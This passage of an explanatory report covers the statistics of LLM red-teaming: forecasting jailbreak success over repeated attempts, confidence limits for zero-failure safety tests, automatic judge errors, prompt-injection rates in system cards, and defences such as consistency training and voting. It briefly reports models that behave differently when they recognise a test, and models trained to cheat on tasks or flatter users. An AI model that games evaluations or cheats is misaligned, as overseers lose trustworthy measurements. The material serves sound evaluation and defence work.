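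Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used a Beta distribution in this way, for mathematics and programming problems as well as harmful requests. They criticize the more common method, which plots success rates for small numbers of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. The points on the plot all come from the same replies, so they aren't independent, and a power law may appear only at large $N$. Some of the extended lines gave success rates above 100%.

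Kazdan and colleagues recommend spending most of the attempts on requests that have rarely or never produced a failure. The difference between a failure probability of 25% and one of 75% has no practical effect after 100 attempts, but the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% matters a great deal. They could check their forecasts against only 10,000 attempts per problem, and they warn that AI companies need to forecast several orders of magnitude further.

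### Why rankings can reverse

An attack that succeeds less often on a single attempt can succeed on more requests over many attempts. Suppose attack A always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance of working on each attempt at any request. A succeeds six times as often on the first attempt. By the seventh attempt, B has succeeded at least once on slightly more requests than A, and by the hundredth it has done so on 99% of them, while A stays at 30%.

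Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed with repeated attempts. One was more successful on a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it within 15 attempts.

| Attack | α | β | ASR@1 implied by the fit | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead at one attempt | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75% |
| Ahead at 15 attempts and beyond | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 93% |

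Both values are well below 1 for the attack that led at first, so it nearly always works on many requests and almost never works on many others. More attempts add little in either group. The other attack rarely works reliably, but there are fewer requests on which it almost never works.

The ranking of models can also reverse. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, with only a few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with about 1,000 samples per request it answered more. A buyer relying on a short test would have picked the model that was worse under repeated attempts.

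Some published comparisons don't give each attack the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The first had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 replies per request, and the second had a success rate of 32% with a single reply. When each could use at most five replies, the rates were 16% and 66%. The change also affected how the first attack searched for prompts, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

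### The worst prompt in a large deployment

SABER forecasts what happens when an attacker tries each request many times. A company about to release a model also has to consider millions of different prompts, most of which will be sent only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of them from a test of a few hundred prompts.

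They start from the failure probability of each prompt, which they call its elicitation probability. For a deployment with $n$ prompts, they forecast the highest failure probability among them, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one unsafe reply when each prompt gets one reply:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

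A test of 1,000 prompts probably won't include the kind of prompt that turns up once in 100,000, so the researchers extrapolate. They convert each failure probability into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten scores and extend it.

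Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest failure probability is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$. About one prompt in 100 reaches the lower level and one in 1,000 the higher, so a tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, as the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts. One more step gives 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The worst prompt in the test fails once in 10,000 replies, but the forecast is that a full deployment will include one that fails about once in 60. (The real method uses all ten scores, not just two.)

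To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. They measured failure probabilities in two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 prompts, the figure was 72%.

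The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line depends on only ten prompts, so an unusual test set can change its slope a lot.

The extreme-value forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time because it extrapolated from typical prompts instead of the most dangerous ones. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the extreme-value forecasts tend to overestimate the risk. That is safer than SABER's tendency to underestimate it.

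In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated harm by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes far less computing than drawing thousands of replies. This can understate the real risk, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did, the forecast predicted such a prompt in 75% of cases.

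Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with a judge's verdict on whole replies. Their statistical method can estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. They applied it to 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using 30% of the rewordings to forecast results for the other 70%. If a share $F$ of prompts have a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that the worst of $n$ prompts exceeds it is $1-F^n$. The forecasts were close at several thresholds. However, the researchers split the rewordings at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests, which is easier than forecasting for new kinds of request.

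### What breaks the forecasts

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ assumes independent attempts with a fixed failure probability. It therefore doesn't apply to repeated requests within one conversation, or to identical prompts on a deterministic server, which amount to a single attempt. An update to the model or its filters can also change $p$ partway through.

Attackers who adapt can do much better than the formula suggests. Kazdan and colleagues state that their method excludes attempts that depend on earlier ones, such as jailbreaks that an attacker revises after each refusal. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each revision adds one percentage point, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 10% if every attempt had a 1% chance. The company can also adapt, for example by limiting how many attempts each user gets.

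Both forecasting methods also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Feng and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if any of these does. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in two families of attack, the best single version failed on some prompts where other versions succeeded. A forecast fitted only to the best version may therefore leave out part of the risk. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when prompts change after release, but they note that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model and that ordinary users may find new uses for it.

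Ordinary rewording can change a failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated Llama-3.1-8B's failure probability at about one in 8 million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings the estimate was 28%. Someone who sent the original 10,000 times would have about a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful reply, while someone who sent that rewording twice would have a 48% chance. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be somewhat too high, but when the researchers sampled replies to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful ones did appear sooner.

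SABER's basic law also implies that an attacker will eventually break every request, because under a Beta distribution no request has a failure probability of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for cases where this is wrong, such as when a filter always blocks certain requests. If 20% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow the earlier example, ASR@1000 is 71% instead of 89% and can never exceed 80%.

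Testing alone can't establish what share of requests will never produce a harmful reply. A request with a failure probability of one in 100,000 still has about a 90% chance of producing 10,000 safe replies in a row. In the 10,000-sample experiment, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful replies to 82% of the requests. Some of those requests may be unbreakable, and others may have failed with more attempts.

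## How far can a safety test result be trusted?

A safety test with no failures shows less than most readers would expect. If a model replies safely to 300 separate prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be nearly 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million replies, all of them safe. These bounds also assume that the judge labels replies correctly, but automatic judges make many mistakes on the replies that attacks produce. Published attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare because testers use different prompts, settings, judges and numbers of attempts.

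### What zero failures can show

Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts at random from some source, sends each one once and gets only safe replies. If prompts from that source have an average failure probability of $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a clean run unlikely, so the tester can reject every value for which the chance is below 5%. The largest value that survives satisfies

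$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the upper limit is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model produces no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were above that limit, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The limit is 1% after 300 clean trials. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean trials, or about five weeks at one reply per second. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Failures also raise the limit. At 95% confidence, it is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two.

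Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a language model, the equivalent question is how well the judge detects unsafe responses.

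AI companies don't always report such a limit on the failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests before the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. One test used 300 harmful requests about elections. Mythos 5.1 replied harmlessly to 99.67% of them, plus or minus 0.66 percentage points, so the interval extends past 100%. The older Mythos 5 scored 100%, and the table gives no margin. The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ for a score $s$, is zero when the score is perfect, which would wrongly suggest certainty. If each model answered each request once, the limits on the failure rate are about 1.6% for Mythos 5.1 and 1% for Mythos 5, and the test gives no real reason to prefer either.

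### Why 3,000 replies may count as 100

The $3/n$ rule for the upper limit on the failure rate requires independent trials, but replies to the same prompt share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard to refuse. A tester might send each of 100 prompts 30 times and get 3,000 safe replies. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the 29 repeats of each prompt add nothing, so the tester has run only 100 trials. The upper limit is then $3/100$, or 3%, rather than $3/3{,}000$, or 0.1%.

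Survey statisticians have a formula for cases in between, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, applies to model testing. With $m$ replies to each prompt, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent replies by a factor of

$$1+\rho(m-1)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure probability and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. At $\rho = 0.1$, the factor for 30 replies per prompt is 3.9, so 3,000 replies carry as much information as 769 independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, they carry as much as 194. The Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used in their simulations implies a $\rho$ of 0.19, which makes 3,000 replies equivalent to about 470 independent ones.

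A test with no failures gives no information about $\rho$, so the cautious choice is to count prompts rather than attempts. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers had ten attempts at Fable 5.1 in each of 110 web-browsing scenarios, and none succeeded when the strongest safeguards were on. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.27% on the success rate per attempt. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios where at least one of ten such attempts would work.

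When a test produces failures, the uncertainty in the failure rate can be estimated with the method recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which is to average the replies to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Suppose ten of 100 prompts fail on all 30 replies and the other 90 never fail. The failure rate is 10%. Pooling the 3,000 replies as if they were independent gives a 95% interval of 8.9 to 11.1%, while treating each prompt as one observation gives 4.1 to 15.9%.

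The same problem arises when questions are related, such as translations or rewordings of one request. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when calculated by passage and 0.44 when calculated by question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related questions at random and checks how much the result varies.

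*GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for these corrections, below which the corrected errors still tend to be too small. *Position* (2025) argues against using the standard intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and proposes a Bayesian model that estimates each group's rate along with the overall rate.

Clustering can determine whether a difference between models is statistically significant. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The table has no confidence intervals. If all 610 runs were independent, the margin of error on the 90.3% would be about 2.3 points and the gap would be clear. If the ten runs of each prompt always agreed, the margin would be 7.4 points and the gap could easily be chance. Miller recommends comparing the two models prompt by prompt,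 which removes the variation from some prompts being harder for both. Anthropic already has the data to do this.

New prompts are therefore more useful than repeats for measuring an average rate. Miller gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Increasing the replies per question from one to two reduces the variance of the average by a third, and increasing them to six reduces it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In that example, 1,000 questions asked once give half the standard error of 100 questions asked ten times. Repeats are still necessary for learning how individual prompts behave, as in Larsen's flip rates or the SABER forecasts.

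Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy. In the same example, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into a certain success and the rest into certain failures. That removes the variation between replies but triples the variation between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which repeats can't reduce. Greedy decoding can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, the true average is 67%, but a greedy test gives 75%.

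### How often automatic judges are wrong

All of these intervals describe the labels that a judge assigned. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a large check of such labels by people. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and an automatic judge flagged the replies it considered harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of the flagged replies on a scale from explicit refusal to full compliance. Partial compliance counted as harmful, and so did instructions that wouldn't work. Even so, people found only 1,437 of the replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

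The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model, so its accuracy depended on which model it was judging. Adjusting the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. Combining judges didn't either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

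These are hard cases because the human reviewers saw only replies that a judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that judges recognize easily. A judge's accuracy over a whole test should therefore be well above 57%. The audit also can't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But an attack success rate (ASR) counts flagged replies, so mistakes among them directly affect the published number.

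Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would report a successful attack on 63% of requests after 100 attempts each, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relies on mass sampling had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting the attack as successful.

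Judges also miss harmful replies, sometimes only because the style has changed. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 human-labeled replies, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, news or a story. People who labeled the rewritten replies from scratch agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Four judges then labeled every version at temperature zero.

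| Judge | Unsafe replies missed, original | Unsafe replies missed, as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The largest increase, 24 points, amounts to 12 of the 50 unsafe replies. WildGuard's increase amounts to only five replies, so its size is uncertain. Llama Guard didn't miss more unsafe replies, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the safe ones when they were written as stories, up from 12%. Bullet points made little difference to any judge.

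If a judge catches only a share $c$ of harmful replies, zero flags in $n$ trials support a limit of $3/(cn)$, which is weaker than $3/n$. For the HarmBench judge reading stories, $c$ is 0.64, so 300 trials with no flags support a limit of 1.6% instead of 1%. For ShieldGemma, the limit would be $10/n$, or 3.3% for the same 300 trials.

### Asking the judge more than once

A judge that samples its verdicts can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten. They tested four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Compared with a single verdict, the stricter rule lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. One attack's rate fell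 from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The cause was the judge's temperature. At temperature zero, all ten verdicts on a reply matched, so requiring all ten to be harmful made no difference. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered the ten-verdict success rate of one attack from 86% to 32%. A fall is expected under this rule, because a reply that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row. The paper's introduction contradicts its results by describing the effect as inflating success rates.

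The experiment used only ten prompts, so one changed result moves a rate by 10 percentage points, and the exact figures may not hold up on a larger set. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts makes the definition of success stricter but not necessarily more accurate, because it excludes borderline replies whether or not they are harmful. A judge at temperature zero, by contrast, gives the same verdict every time, even when it is wrong. Repeated verdicts measure only a judge's consistency, so checking its accuracy requires a comparison with human labels.

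### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on an old one, that would not show that the new drug is better.

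Some published studies have mistakenly compared jailbreak success rates that were based on different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one. Their attack had 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if the best reply was harmful, while the other attack had only one attempt.

A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of attempts and include plain repetition as a baseline. That baseline can be strong. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at temperature 2.0, 83% of the requests got at least one reply judged harmful. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most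 of the other jailbreaks were below 60%.

The same 160 requests fail the second condition, because many weren't harmful. One was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

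Judge error can also create a difference between two equally safe models. If a judge flags a share $T$ of harmful replies and a share $F$ of safe ones, and the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$T\alpha + F(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful replies 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and the researchers ask testers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

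When harmful replies are rare, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would give a measured rate of about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate.

### Where else the noise comes from

*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through the testing process, from choosing prompts to judging replies. Common collections contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and many studies use a subset, sometimes as small as 40. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A test of that size could not reliably detect a defence that lowered the true rate from 50% to 45%. Training on prompts that resemble the test prompts can also make a model look safer than it is.

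Software details also affect the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several reasonable settings, varying the template that formats the conversation, the rules for which characters the attack could use, and the precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. When they left out the system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's prompt, it was 47%. Papers often don't report these choices, so a reader who sees 71% in one paper and 85% in another can't tell whether the second attack is better.

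At the judging stage, researchers compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The researchers suggest that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence should check about 100 replies by hand, because either can change how a model writes. Checking 100 replies gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. If the judge is right on 90 of them, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

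Beyer and colleagues also give reasons against requiring larger test sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, so larger sets would exclude researchers with small budgets. A small set is enough when the effect is large. A defence that cuts successes from 45 out of 50 to 5 out of 50 clearly has some effect against that attack, even if the exact rate is uncertain. This argument is weaker for claims of safety, which involve distinguishing a very small rate from a slightly smaller one.

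### How developers report repeated attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts, mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or other material that a model reads while doing a task. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, built from attacks that had worked in public competitions.

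| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts. A buyer learns much more from rates at three attempt counts than from a single rate. The card also reports five successful attacks in 7,124 runs for Fable 5.1. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for a single attempt would be roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. The real uncertainty is greater because all the runs came from 37 scenarios.

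For coding tasks, the card reports attack successes both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards for prompt injection, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had had a 9.26% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every scenario. Both figures are needed to see that the weakness is concentrated in some scenarios.

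Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and ran it on the same scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had not changed, so a reader who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do. Anthropic considers both tests unusually favorable to the attacker, because it trained on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually can't do that, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection.

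These figures measure the whole product, including its filter and fallback model, more than Fable 5.1 alone. In the test with the weaker attacker, a cybersecurity filter diverted most requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the filter had let these through, so they aren't a fair sample. Gray Swan also found that a changed default setting had caused some runs marked "without thinking" in earlier cards to use reasoning.

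A success rate measured on a single attempt can understate the risk from repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt against a system that operates a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same kind of attack never succeeded in a coding setting.

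In a post about its Astra model, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a single percentage doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by retrying.

Results also go out of date quickly. The September figures no longer describe Anthropic's newest models, which it released on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis linked such recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, and criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour.

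### What a test result should state

A usable result identifies the system, including its version, settings and filters, and the date of the test. It gives the source and number of the prompts, the kind of attack and the number of attempts per prompt. It defines a failure and reports how people checked the judge. Finally, it gives the number of failures with an interval that treats the prompt as the unit. An invented example fits all of this into one sentence:

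> In October 2026, we tested version 3.1 of the assistant with default settings and all filters on. We drew 600 requests at random from September's blocked traffic and sent each one, without rewording, in ten separate conversations. Six requests (1.0%; 95% interval by request, 0.4% to 2.2%) got at least one harmful reply. Two reviewers applied our published policy to every reply the judge flagged and to 1,000 random replies it passed, and found nothing harmful among those 1,000.

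A reader can use this sentence to estimate how many failures the test may have missed. The judge passed almost 6,000 replies, and the reviewers read 1,000 of them. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 0.3% of the passed replies, or about 18, could still be harmful. If each of those came from a different request that the test had counted as safe, there would be 24 failures instead of 6, a rate of 4%. To lower this upper limit, the company would have to pay people to read more of the replies the judge passed.

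## What makes safe responses more repeatable, and at what cost?

Training and separate filters have the largest measured effects. In published tests, each has cut the success rate of jailbreaks from around half or more to a few percent, but usually also led to some harmless requests being refused. Voting over several replies makes rare failures much rarer but frequent ones more frequent. Limiting how often each user can try can greatly reduce an attacker's chances, though it doesn't make any single reply safer. Batch-invariant serving and a lower temperature also make replies more repeatable, but they don't help when the most probable reply to a prompt is unsafe.

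### Training on the model's own plain refusals

Many jailbreaks get a model to answer requests that it refuses when asked plainly. Consistency training teaches the model to give the jailbroken version of a request the same reply it gave to the plain version, so nobody has to write the target replies. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on several Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. For each model, they kept only the requests that it refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples.

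This method, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model so that its internal state on the jailbroken prompt matches its state on the plain one. Averaged over two sets of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model.

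The size of that loss is uncertain. The test used only 191 harmless requests, chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer wrongful refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would recover much of the loss, but they didn't test this.

BCT trains on replies that the model wrote before training started. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models tend to memorize the wording of such replies. In their alternative, OPCT, the model being trained writes a new reply to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each token of that reply. The penalty for token $y_t$ is

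$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{altered prompt}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid \text{plain prompt})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_T$ the probability under the frozen copy. (Both also depend on the reply's earlier tokens.) Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 4.7% after the plain request and a jailbreak raises it to 40%. The penalty is then $\ln(0.40/0.047)$, or about 2.1, and training pushes the probability back down.

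Han and colleagues tested three small models on each task. The share of answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and 8.1% with OPCT. After OPCT, all three models gave the same answer with and without the suggestion more than 88% of the time. This rate directly measures repeatability across different wordings of a prompt, but not across repeated responses to the same wording.

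For jailbreaks, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each model. It succeeded on 97% of test requests against the original models and on at most about 1% after OPCT. After BCT, it succeeded on about 12% and 4% for two Qwen models and almost never for gpt-oss-20b, an average of about 5%. The abstract gives BCT an average defence rate of 87%, which doesn't match these figures. The test set had only 100 requests, so the true rate could be as high as 3% even where no attack succeeded.

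BCT worked well on gpt-oss-20b, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests and lowered its accuracy to below 10% on three general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. OPCT preserved much more of the model's ability, but training the three models took about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT.

Consistency training may also help when a user keeps pushing. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers for up to 20 turns, which makes this model write as if it were distressed. BCT almost eliminated the distressed replies. ACT and two related methods that match internal states made these replies more common and weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests. The experiment measured tone in one model, so it is only indirect evidence about whether consistency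 training keeps models from giving in.

### When training makes a bad habit consistent

Consistency training depends on the model's reply to the plain prompt being good. If that reply is bad, the training teaches the model to give it to more prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem through their choice of requests.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training without such a model to start from. At the UK AI Security Institute, they deliberately gave open models one of four faults and applied seven kinds of consistency training. Models that had learned to cheat on tasks did so less in 63% of runs, and models that had learned to give broadly harmful answers improved in 72%. But models that had learned to confirm a user's wrong arithmetic improved in only 25% of runs, and ACT increased this fault by an average of 18.8 percentage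 points.

The researchers suggest that cheating takes many forms and is easily disrupted, while agreeing with the user follows a stable pattern that training can reinforce. The increase averaged about 20 points in base versions of Llama and was close to zero in versions already trained on human preferences. A finished commercial model is therefore at less risk of this increase, although nobody knows how well deliberately induced faults represent natural ones. Willingness to help with harmful requests also rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113. Developers should therefore repeat their safety tests after consistency training, as Africa and Mani recommend.

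Some wrongful refusals may come from the way training examples phrase a refusal. Safety examples typically open with an apology and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on the same examples with and without the apology. On one test of harmless requests that sound risky, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% when trained with the apology and 71% when trained without it. Removing the apology left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test but raised it from 2% to 6% on another. Average success rates for jailbreak-style requests were nearly the same, at 21% and 20%.

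Qi and colleagues found that most of the effect of safety training comes from a refusal's opening words. Kim and Kim's results suggest that these stock openings also teach a model to react to alarming words rather than to what the user wants.

### Voting over several replies

A service can also draw several replies to the same prompt, label each as a refusal or an answer, and follow the majority. If each of $n$ replies refuses independently with probability $q$, and $n$ is odd, the majority refuses with probability

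$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

A stricter rule refuses if even one reply does. With five replies, the two rules give:

| One reply refuses | Majority of five refuses | At least one of five refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

Voting makes the model's usual decision more consistent, whether or not that decision is right. For a harmful request that the model refuses 90% of the time, voting reduces the failure probability from 10% to 0.9%. If the model refuses the request only 40% of the time, voting raises the failure probability from 60% to 68%. The stricter rule would prevent most of these failures, but it would also raise a 5% rate of wrongful refusals to 23%.

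Majority voting helps most when unsafe responses are already rare. If a prompt gets an unsafe response 1% of the time, a majority vote gives one about once in 100,000 votes, so the chance of at least one unsafe response in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 0.1%. An attacker can respond by looking for prompts that get unsafe responses more than half the time, because voting makes an unsafe response to those prompts even more likely.

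Generating five replies takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and the service can't show the user any text until it has counted the votes. Voting also needs random sampling, since five greedy replies on a deterministic server would be identical.

A vote is least reliable when the model is close to evenly divided, and a reliable result can take many samples. In an experiment for *ProbGuard*, a filter described below, researchers estimated the chance of an unsafe reply from different numbers of samples and used each estimate to classify cases as safe or unsafe. The decisions differed from those based on 128 samples in 5.6% of cases with eight samples, 3.6% with 16 and 0.8% with 64.

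Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies differs from voting. Africa and Mani prove that if replies with higher scores are more likely to be misaligned, choosing this way increases the risk of a misaligned reply, and drawing more replies raises that risk further or leaves it unchanged. Drawing more replies therefore improves safety only if safe replies tend to score higher.

### Filters that run alongside the model

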